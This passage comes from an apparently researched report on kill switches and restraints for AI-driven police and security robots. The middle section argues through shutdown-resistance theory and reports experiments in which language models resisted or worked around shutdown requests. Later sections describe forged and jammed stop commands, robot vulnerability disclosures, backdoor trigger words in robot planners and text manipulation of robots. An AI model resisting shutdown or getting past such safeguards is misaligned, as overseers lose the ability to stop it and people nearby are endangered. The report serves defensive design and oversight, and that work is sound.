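The SR-1 has the strongest safety credentials of the four because the testing company UL has certified it. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) reports the certification, and Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes how the arm returns to full speed when the area is clear. The system has its own sensors, as an independent restraint should, but they watch one production cell, and a patrol robot would drive out of their view.

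Supervisor is closer to a collar for mobile robots. Robotics 24/7's *MODEX 2026* describes it as an independent layer that monitors lidar and other distance data. Open Navigation and 3Laws say that 3Laws uses control barrier functions, the mathematics behind the distance limiter, and that the product comes in one free and two paid versions. Because Supervisor is software, a buyer has to make sure it runs on a separate computer. Otherwise one crash could disable both Supervisor and the navigation.

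Nvidia takes almost the opposite approach to Princeton's. It presents Halos as a single platform for AI computing and safety, and Mint quotes the company's Amit Goel as saying that the "safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Giving the safety system more information about the task should reduce needless stops, but the Princeton checker gives up some of that information to make itself harder to manipulate. Nvidia's approach makes sense in a factory, where most dangers come from faults and accidents, but separation matters more on a police robot that somebody may try to misuse. Using Halos doesn't by itself make a robot certified. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia's inspection laboratory helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV and UL.

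In March 2026, Amazon was still developing its own version, a supervisor that watches AI-driven warehouse robots while they run. Negri (2026) proposes this supervisor in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, arguing that established safety standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour completely in advance.

### What a collar costs

Weight matters most on small machines. A 3 kg collar would add about 9 per cent to the weight of a Spot but less than 1 per cent to that of a T7. It would shorten a drone's flight or prevent take-off. A collar placed high on a humanoid would raise the robot's centre of mass and make a fall more likely.

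False stops add up because a collar checks so many commands. A filter that checks commands ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 wrongly blocks a command, the robot stops unnecessarily about three times per shift.

Blocking lawful actions is a bigger problem for police than for factories. A limiter with d_min = 1 m would prevent a robot from handing a phone to a hostage-taker or dragging a wounded officer to safety. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) reports that, in tests, safeguards on AI models that direct forceful robot movements reduced helpful as well as harmful behaviour. A police collar would need a few pre-approved exceptions, each with a time limit and a record of who used it.

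A rule such as "do not harm" doesn't solve this, because somebody has to define harm. *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* asked how to formalise harm decades ago, and Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) notes that there is still no universal definition. A robot that pins an armed man hurts him but may save the people behind him. Even recognising a human is difficult. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, by a rescue-robot researcher, describes a colleague who told the press that his robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. Such a robot might avoid a radiator but hit a person whose thick winter coat hides their body heat.

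A second AI model could make these judgments. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SAFER, a system in which a separate safety model works independently of the planner's context. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a separate check against written rules held up well even when the main model was compromised, though the paper cautions that such rules also depend on a strong model to interpret them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that a second language model is also fallible. Hamed Hassani, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end".

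The case for a collar is therefore strongest when its rules limit physical quantities such as speed and distance. Anyone with a tape measure and a stopwatch can test whether a robot stays below 1 m/s within 3 m of a person. Police should add a command filter only for specific dangers that a sensor can confirm, and leave decisions about whether force is justified to a person who is accountable for them.

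## Whether an AI-driven robot has reason to resist being stopped

A robot that keeps moving after someone orders it to stop may have a fault or a dead radio link, or an intruder may be controlling it. Some AI researchers and philosophers expect another cause in more capable machines. Software that plans towards a goal may calculate that preventing the stop would help it reach that goal. Their argument doesn't require the robot to have feelings or a survival instinct. When they write that a robot "prefers" something, they mean only that its software ranks one outcome above another and chooses actions accordingly.

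### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a security robot has the goal of keeping people out of a closed garage until 6 a.m., and a guard walks over at 2 a.m. to switch it off. The argument that it will evade him has six premises:

1. The software chooses actions by predicting how well each one serves its goal.
2. A robot that is off keeps nobody out, so the software predicts a worse result if the guard reaches the switch.
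3. The software's model of the world includes the switch and what the guard is about to do.
4. At least one available action, such as driving away, makes the stop less likely.
5. That action costs less, measured by the goal, than the stop would.
6. Nothing else in the software's goals counts against evading the guard.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which holds for many goals besides guarding garages. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a short version by Stuart Russell, one of its four authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

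The sixth premise is the weakest. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on helps the robot protect the garage but conflicts with obeying the guard. The outcome depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument leaves unspecified. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause a global catastrophe, but the point applies equally to a garage robot.

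Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour staying on. As Thorstad explains, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider a system in a situation its training never covered, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards of two outcomes produces another, equally likely goal that makes staying on better, provided the system gives enough weight to the distant future. If there are many ways of staying on, there are many such swaps, and the goals that favour shutting down are a small minority.

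Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most possible goals are weak evidence of how a particular system will behave. Both objections are persuasive for a commercial robot, whose maker chose its goal and can test how it responds to being stopped.

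### Which robots it could apply to

The third premise excludes simple patrol robots. Their controllers work with a map, a route and nearby obstacles, and do not model the robot's off switch. If such a robot steered away from a guard reaching for its button, it would be avoiding the guard as it would any pedestrian. This would still be a dangerous design fault, but the remedy would be to change the avoidance rule for people near the button. Cruise said its driverless taxi that pulled away from police was also following an ordinary driving rule. The premise also excludes bomb-disposal robots under direct control, because the operator does the planning.

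A robot whose planner is a large language model is more likely to have reason to resist being stopped. The model has learned from text about guards and off switches, so it could predict from a description of the scene that the guard is about to end its task. But Perez notes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. A plan to dodge the guard remains text until the robot's controller turns it into movement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the system's reasoning, as a restraint collar would.

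Some language models failed to comply with shutdown requests or worked around them in experiments described by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, and by Thorstad. These models were software agents without bodies, so the results are not evidence about how a robot would behave.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot that could disable its off switch would have reason not to. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

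Suppose the action is to enter a room during a search. Entering is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7, because the robot may find an injured person, and −20 with probability 0.3, because it may startle a gunman. The options then have these values:

- Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she allows the good entry and stops the bad one.

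The robot's payoff is 6 higher if it leaves the switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

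0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring beats acting at once only if e, the human's error rate, is below 6/13, or about 0.46. That limit is high, but it falls as the robot becomes more confident that acting will turn out well. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain of a good outcome, it has reason to defer only to a human who never errs.

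A single error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she would wrongly block the good entry about 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only about 2 per cent of the time. Deferring would then yield about 6.1.

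The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. By the same reasoning, a police robot has grounds to bypass an officer if its software rates her judgment too low. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes too inefficient to be useful; a patrol robot, for example, might ask permission at every corner.

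The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A police robot with cameras and access to records would have such sources.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when a human and an AI have different information, giving either of them more can make the AI defer either more or less to the human. Better sensors could therefore make a robot less likely to obey a stop order. For example, if a robot's thermal camera shows somebody behind a wall, the software may discount a stop order from an officer who can't see that person, even though the officer may know that the person is a colleague.

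### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and repeats the actions that earned the highest rewards. If a guard often halts the robot at a loading dock, the robot may learn to stay away from the dock or the guard.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to avoid this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains their definition of safe interruptibility. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again.

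Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for inspecting the dock and 7 for patrolling a quieter route. A guard halts it on half its visits to the dock, and it gets no points for those visits. If the robot averages the points it has received, it values the dock at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and switches to the quieter route. A robot using Q-learning, a common learning rule, values the dock by the best action available there, which is still worth 10. It keeps going to the dock, where the guard can keep stopping it. The 2017 paper reports that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot explores its options enough.

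The method assumes that an interruption takes effect whatever the robot does. The guard also can't interrupt every visit to the dock early in training, or the robot would never learn what the dock is worth, though he can interrupt nearly every visit later. Even if both conditions are met, the guarantee covers only what the robot would learn with unlimited training, so it offers little assurance about a robot after a few weeks of patrols.

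The main objection to safe interruptibility is that it addresses only what a robot learns from being stopped. It gives a planner that already understands its switch no reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two approaches complementary because their game addresses this second problem. A maker could also avoid the learning problem by freezing the robot's software before delivery, so that the robot learns nothing from what guards do on site.

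### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for an artificial agent. It should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, it should neither prevent nor cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest an agent will often try to prevent or cause the press if it meets some seemingly modest conditions.

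In the first theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Suppose it values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and somebody will press the button with probability 0.5 if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Blocking access lowers the probability to 0.1 and raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the agent blocks access. If the two values were reversed, it would try to get itself switched off, perhaps by driving at a guard. The agent has no reason to interfere only if the two values are equal.

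The second theorem is that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will, in many situations, prefer either to stay on or to shut down.

According to the pre-publication abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, the third theorem shows that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose tampering loses the agent 5 points now, and staying on gains it 1 point per day from tomorrow. An agent that values each day at 80 per cent of the day before values the total future gain at 4 points, so it leaves the button alone. At 90 per cent, the gain is worth 9 points, so the agent tampers. This is awkward for designers because a robot needs some patience to plan a long patrol.

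The first theorem rests on six assumptions. Five of them concern consistent choice:

- The agent's preferences don't run in circles.
- They don't change when other options become available.
- A higher chance of a better outcome is better.
- Exchanging equally good outcomes makes no difference.
- The agent plans by predicting its own later choices.

Philosophers dispute several of these assumptions, but Thorstad accepts them for the sake of argument and argues against the sixth, which is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

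Thorstad's counterexample is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a robot could normally prefer to finish its patrol but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and the robot may also give weight to obeying. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning that it was about to cause a catastrophe.

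That reply is less reassuring for police work. A robot that would heed a warning about mass death might still conclude that a guard has misjudged a routine trespass, and keep going. Thornley's theorems don't show that this will happen, but they give a buyer good reason to ask how a robot's planner treats its kill switch.

Another response is to build an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained software this way in simple grid games. The software learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that such an agent can miss coins it could have collected. In one example, pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent tends to press it, but the neutral agent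 does so only about half the time. A patrol robot with the same neutrality might have no reason to recharge its battery.

### Ranking the stop command above every other aim

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that a robot rank obeying the stop command above everything else. A simpler design would give it a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot obeys when stopping means losing five tasks but not when it means losing eleven. A larger bonus only raises that limit. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer tell a good patrol from a bad one, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10.

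Benavoli and colleagues instead use lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by how well they comply with the human's instruction to stop or stay on, and considers the value of the task only to choose among options that comply equally well. Staying on counts as compliance when nobody has ordered a stop, so the robot also has no reason to switch itself off.

They suggest building this ranking into the robot, because software may not learn it reliably from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether the human had ordered a stop, the software learns whichever choice was more common and applies it everywhere. A robot trained mostly on uninterrupted patrols would then favour staying on even after a stop order.

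The proposal relies on a clear command and on something outside the software that can bring the machine to a safe state. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which a crew can switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. A humanoid robot halfway up a staircase has no such backup, so obeying a command to shut down could make it fall on somebody. How to implement the ranking in a working system is also an open question.

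Absolute priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider the stop command an easier case because its meaning is relatively clear. But this clarity helps only after the order arrives. Before then, almost any movement slightly changes the chance that the robot will receive a later order. For example, driving round a corner can weaken its radio signal.

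If the ranking covers future orders, this tiny difference outweighs the whole patrol, and the robot always stays beside the guard. If it covers only orders already received, the robot can drive out of range without breaking the rule. The second version is more practical, provided a separate heartbeat stop halts the robot when it loses contact.

### When the wrong person presses the switch

These models leave out whether the person pressing the switch has the authority to stop the robot, a question police can't avoid. The Off-Switch Game has one human, whose interests the robot serves. Benavoli and colleagues also model one human and leave cases with several people to future work. On a street, anybody who can reach an emergency stop can press it, including a suspect who wants to escape. Even among police, an operator may order a robot forward while a supervisor orders it to stop, and a model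 with one human can't determine which order the robot should follow.

The numbers from the Off-Switch Game show how this changes the robot's incentives. Suppose a burglar stops the robot whenever its action would help the owner and lets it continue whenever the action would do harm. If the robot puts the probability that it is dealing with this burglar at q, and otherwise expects a faultless supervisor, deferring yields

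7 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 7 − 13q

This is the earlier formula with suspicion replacing error. Once q exceeds about 0.46, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. A planner built on this model would therefore resist people it classified as suspicious, and it could misclassify them. For example, it might classify a father pulling a patrol robot away from his child as a vandal.

Lexical priority has the opposite weakness, because the robot obeys a burglar as readily as a supervisor. Perez cites a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Some of the language models that Biyani and colleagues tested also obeyed unauthorised shutdown requests.

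Identity checks help with commands sent over a network, but the father has no password and no time to enter one. He could use a button that cuts motor power without going through the robot's planning software. The burglar could use it too, so a police force that installs one has to plan for malicious stops. The button is still safer than letting the robot's software decide, during an accident, whether to obey the person pressing it.

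## Attacks on stops and restraints by outsiders

An attacker may want to block a kill switch, so that a robot he has hijacked keeps driving despite its operator's attempts to halt it, or to trigger a false stop, so that a patrol robot stands still while he climbs the fence. Failure rates per hour are little help in assessing these risks, because they describe worn parts that fail at random, whereas an attacker chooses when to act. A few months after the Dallas killing, Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, pointed out that hackers had already broken into drones, cars and medical devices, and expected police robots to be vulnerable too.

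### Preventing a needed stop

An emergency stop button that cuts motor power directly is hard to defeat from a distance. A broken wire also stops the robot, so crude sabotage triggers a false stop instead of disabling the button. To disable the button, an attacker has to open the casing and bypass it. But if the button only sends a message to the main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can make it ignore the message.

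The radio link is easier to attack. Jamming, which overwhelms a signal with radio noise, can keep a stop command from reaching the robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) warns that a jammed robot may continue with its last command if it has no fail-safe. One fail-safe is a heartbeat signal, a regular message that the robot must keep receiving or it stops, though an intruder who impersonates the operator can keep sending it.

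Impersonation can even undo a stop that has already worked. Trend Micro's *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* describes tests on cranes and other machines at working sites, where researchers could switch a machine back on after its operator had triggered the emergency stop. The remote controls had passcodes and virtual fences, but the designers had meant these to prevent accidents, not attacks. The academic version of the study, *A Security Evaluation of Industrial Radio Remote Controllers*, reports that the researchers' disclosures led to the first security patches for such devices.

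When a stop command travels through the maker's servers, whoever controls those servers can discard it and may also be able to keep the supervisor from noticing that a stop is needed. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes CORMAND2, an attack on industrial robots that changes what the machine does while the monitoring data look normal. Owners may not know how closely their robots are connected to the maker. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the Unitree G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator.

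A restraint collar has separate hardware, so an intruder who has taken over the robot's computer still has to defeat the collar. He could steal the key that authorises changes to its rules, or feed its sensors false readings so that a person 1 m away seems to be 3 m away. A command filter can be attacked in more ways than a simple power cut-off because it has to interpret a whole scene. Little is known about how well such filters resist attack. *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to attacks on the safety algorithms of humanoids.

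### Causing a false stop

Anyone close enough to press a robot's emergency stop button can cause a false stop, and the owner can't lock the button without defeating its purpose. The damage is usually small, because the attacker has to stand next to the robot, often in view of its cameras, and a guard can reset the robot.

An attacker with a jammer can work from further away. If the robot has a heartbeat stop, he only has to block the signal for longer than the timeout to make it stop. That risk is worth accepting for a patrol robot in a car park, but it may not be for an armoured robot shielding officers.

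An attacker can also forge the stop command. American trains have this weakness in the radio link between the front of the train and a device at the rear that can apply the brakes. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the link checks messages for transmission errors but doesn't properly verify who sent them. Someone within radio range could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw affects every version of the protocol. The railway association is pursuing replacement equipment, and CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

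A badly timed forged stop can make a legged robot fall. For example, a forged power cut would topple Spot on a staircase. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a communication delay of only 50 milliseconds can also make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase. That would apply to a robot whose footwork depends on the communication link, but a short delay should not topple Spot, which places its own feet.

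An attacker can use the maker's servers to stop many robots at once. If he controls a fleet-wide stop, one false order halts every robot that can receive it. If the robots run on permits that expire, he can also stop them by blocking the renewals, though this takes longer.

A collar that stops the robot when it loses power or sensor data also stops it when somebody covers the sensors or pulls out the cable. If the collar enforces a boundary, false positioning signals could make it register the robot as outside its permitted area. If the robot listens to people nearby, a stranger may get its language model to halt it by calling out something that sounds like a hazard warning. Making the model less likely to act on false warnings also makes it more likely to ignore a real one.

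### Why a remote stop adds a way in

An attacker has to reach a red button with no network connection in person. A remote stop needs a receiver that is always listening and can halt the motors, so anyone who can imitate the sender can halt them too. If the receiver has no other function, an attacker can only use it to cause a false stop. If the same channel also carries driving commands and software updates, the attacker may gain control of the whole robot. The remote stop should therefore have its own receiver, which can cut the power but cannot restart or steer the robot.

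The robot recognises a genuine sender by a secret key, and a great deal depends on how many robots share it. Suppose a fleet has 500 robots, and the chance that somebody extracts the key from any particular robot in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one theft that year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If all 500 robots share one key, a single theft exposes all of them. The owner must then replace the key in every robot, and must withdraw the robots or run them unprotected until that is done. With separate keys, a theft is just as likely, but it exposes only one robot and the owner replaces only one key. On average, thefts expose about 197 robots a year with a shared key and 0.5 with separate keys.

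Sabouri reports that each Spot robot has its own key, while Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across the fleet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found keys in Unitree's G1 that were the same in every unit.

### Weaknesses disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics, neither encrypted its commands nor checked who had sent them, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. An attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. Researchers also found login details inside the control app, and network ports on the robot's body that accepted any device.

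Nine months later, a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), reported that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use its controls without logging in, including "Stop" and "E-Stop", and so forge a stop command. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep her from regaining control, so she could not send a stop command. Both advisories state that no solution had been reported when they were published, and neither records a real attack.

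The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has had more scrutiny, partly because researchers can afford its cheaper robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects the robots to Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an attacker complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others in Bluetooth range. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

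IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Nottinghamshire police in England had begun testing a Go2, and that Makris says the force ignored attempts to warn it. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It is unclear whether it did. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relays a report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch, but this is second-hand and doesn't rule out a patch.

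In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed further flaws in the G1, the model involved in the Macau incident. This time each robot had its own key, but Unitree's server would unlock a robot's key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could switch off collision detection and other safety checks on a machine weighing about 90 pounds. The intruder could also use one robot to attack others nearby, though Laflamme had tested this on only two robots in one room.

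Unitree handled this report better, adding the ownership check within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000, but the faults in the robot itself remained. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware (the robot's built-in software) up to version 1.5.2 as affected. The Hacker News, in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), could not confirm that any later version fixed the problem. A firmware fix protects only the robots whose owners install it, unlike a server repair, which the maker can carry out in one place.

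### Attacks on the AI model

An attacker can also make the robot's AI model plan something harmful without tampering with the stop. In *MuTRAP*, a study presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid trigger words in a robot's planning system that made it switch from ordinary tasks to harmful ones. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Oxford researcher Barez (2026) describes using text alone to manipulate AI-controlled robots into hazardous actions.

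Safeguards inside the model can't be a robot's only restraint, because if an attacker gets past them, nothing else can stop the motors from carrying out the model's plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that this also applies to well-trained models, because they can still fail in situations their training didn't cover.

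A second model can check the first one's plans, but it can also miss harmful ones. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, tested six language models as judges of household robot plans. When the models judged a whole plan at once, at least 90 per cent of their alarms were correct, but some models missed a large share of the harmful plans. Harm can come from steps that are far apart and dangerous only in combination, such as pouring bleach into a cup, carrying the cup to a table and serving coffee in it. PROTEA therefore checks a plan step by step and tracks what has happened to each object.

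### Defences and their gaps

With authenticated commands, the sender uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the robot rejects any message whose code is wrong. Each code should work only once, or an attacker could record a genuine command and replay it. Trend Micro's researchers found that garage-door openers had this protection but the crane controls they tested did not. Authentication would block the forged commands described in the Vision 60 and railway advisories. It can't prevent jamming, and anyone who has stolen a valid key can still send commands that the robot will accept. The checking software may also be faulty. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes flaws in the security layer of ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, that can cancel its access controls.

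A robot can also check its AI model's actions against a mission that an authorised person has signed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) tested this with a small language model as the planner and a second copy of the model as the attacker. In 60 attempts, the attacker got the planner to propose 36 actions that broke the terms of the mission, such as entering a larger area, and the check rejected all 36. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A check that missed 8 per cent of violations would still catch 36 in a row about one time in 20. Checking actions this way also cannot prevent harm that the signed mission allows.

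Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a stolen key to one robot. It doesn't protect the server that stores or issues the keys, as the 2026 Unitree case shows, and it doesn't stop an attacker from using a software flaw to get in without a key.

**Tamper evidence.** The numbered seals suggested for a collar would also suit the casing and the network ports. But a guard would find a broken seal only at the next check, and an attack over the radio leaves every seal intact. Logs can reveal tampering with software if the robot's own computer can't rewrite them, but an attack like CORMAND2 can falsify the data before they reach the log. A collar with its own wheel sensor would provide a second record, and the robot should stop if it reports standing still while that sensor shows its wheels turning.

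A local button that cuts motor power directly, without using a network, is the best protection against attackers who try to prevent a stop, because attacks on the communication link, the maker's servers or the main computer don't affect it. It is no use on a drone in flight or a robot alone in a building, and it doesn't keep an attacker from pressing it to disable the robot.

*Athena* (2026), which describes a tracked rescue robot, gives a good example of how to test a wireless emergency stop. The robot is designed to cut its power if it receives no message for 300 milliseconds. The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall at 12 m, and reported that it worked reliably throughout. These tests did not include anyone trying to forge or block stop commands, so a police force should also hire specialists to try both on a closed site,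 and repeat the work after every major software update.

Sabouri rates protection for communications as ready for field use, but defences against attacks on sensors and operators as mostly experimental. Only about 15 of the roughly 130 publications in the survey include tests of their findings on four-legged robots. Police will therefore learn about some weaknesses only after the robots are in service, so their purchase contracts should require the maker to fix reported flaws by a deadline.

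## Who may stop a robot and who may restart it

A stop button on a robot's body resists remote attackers, but it works as well for a burglar as for an injured child, so someone has to decide who may use each kind of stop. Perez breaks this decision into four questions: what can be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

### A robot pins a man against a wall

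Suppose a K5, a 190 kg wheeled robot, is patrolling a car park at night with nobody steering it. It drives into a man, pushes him against a wall and keeps pushing. According to eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, a K5 stops or goes around anyone who blocks its way, so here that behaviour has failed.

Stopping a robot can itself cause harm. If a robot has pinned a man, cutting motor power ends the push, but he stays trapped if the brakes then clamp the wheels. The robot must either back away slowly or have a handle that releases its brakes so that people can roll it off him. The handle is more dependable because it works even if the controller has failed.

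Perez compares three older technologies. Anyone may stop an escalator. In a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a toxic release, American law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Trains fall between these two. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

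A patrol robot on level ground is most like the escalator, because halting it is nearly always safe. A bomb-disposal robot holding a live device is more like the chemical plant, and a traffic robot in the middle of a junction is like the train. A police force that owns all three therefore needs more than one rule about who may stop and restart them.

A passer-by who sees that someone can't get away from a robot has enough evidence to stop it. The person could die while the passer-by waits to find out whether the robot is faulty, whereas a mistaken stop interrupts the patrol for a few minutes. Withdrawing a whole fleet requires more evidence, such as signs of the same fault in other robots.

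A man pinned by a robot knows whether he can breathe, but a remote operator may not, because the camera may show only the man's coat. The maker can tell whether other robots have the same fault, which the man can't. Perez warns that with autonomous AI systems, the person best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means to stop it. In one of his scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Similarly, a pinned man with no password can't stop the robot unless it has a stop button.

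### The possible holders

The times below are rough assumptions for this car park, not measurements.

| Holder | Time to stop the robot | What the holder knows best | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person facing the robot | 1–2 s, if he can reach a button | Whether he is hurt or trapped | May be a suspect who wants to escape |
| Bystander | 5–20 s, if she knows about the button | What is happening in plain view | Usually none, but could be an accomplice or a prankster |
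| Officer on the scene | 5–20 s | The scene, and any reason to detain the man | May want the man held |
| Remote operator | About 2 s if watching, minutes if not | The video and recent commands | May have caused the collision |
| Police supervisor | A minute or more | Force policy and the wider operation | Answers for the operation and may protect colleagues |
| Manufacturer | Minutes to hours | The software, and faults in other robots | Sales and legal liability |
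| Outside regulator | Days or longer | Patterns across police forces and makers | Political pressure, and reliance on makers for evidence |

How quickly a remote operator responds depends on whether anyone is watching. A Knightscope representative told eWeek that clients need to assign someone to receive the K5's alerts, look at them in a browser and respond if necessary. Even an assigned operator may be slow, because people lose concentration when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act, as Perez points out. Operators can also misread a warning. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff received several alarms but blamed them on a familiar, harmless problem, and a gas leak killed four workers.

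Someone on site can stop a machine faster. Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a passenger who fell backwards on an escalator while pushing a cart. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. That is quick for an attendant with other duties, but too slow to protect someone being crushed.

The manufacturer is more useful when a fault affects many robots. Knightscope monitors its machines' condition remotely and answers clients' messages in real time, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 security robot* (2025). It may therefore notice a pattern before any client does. But if it halted a fleet, it would in effect be admitting that its product has a fault.

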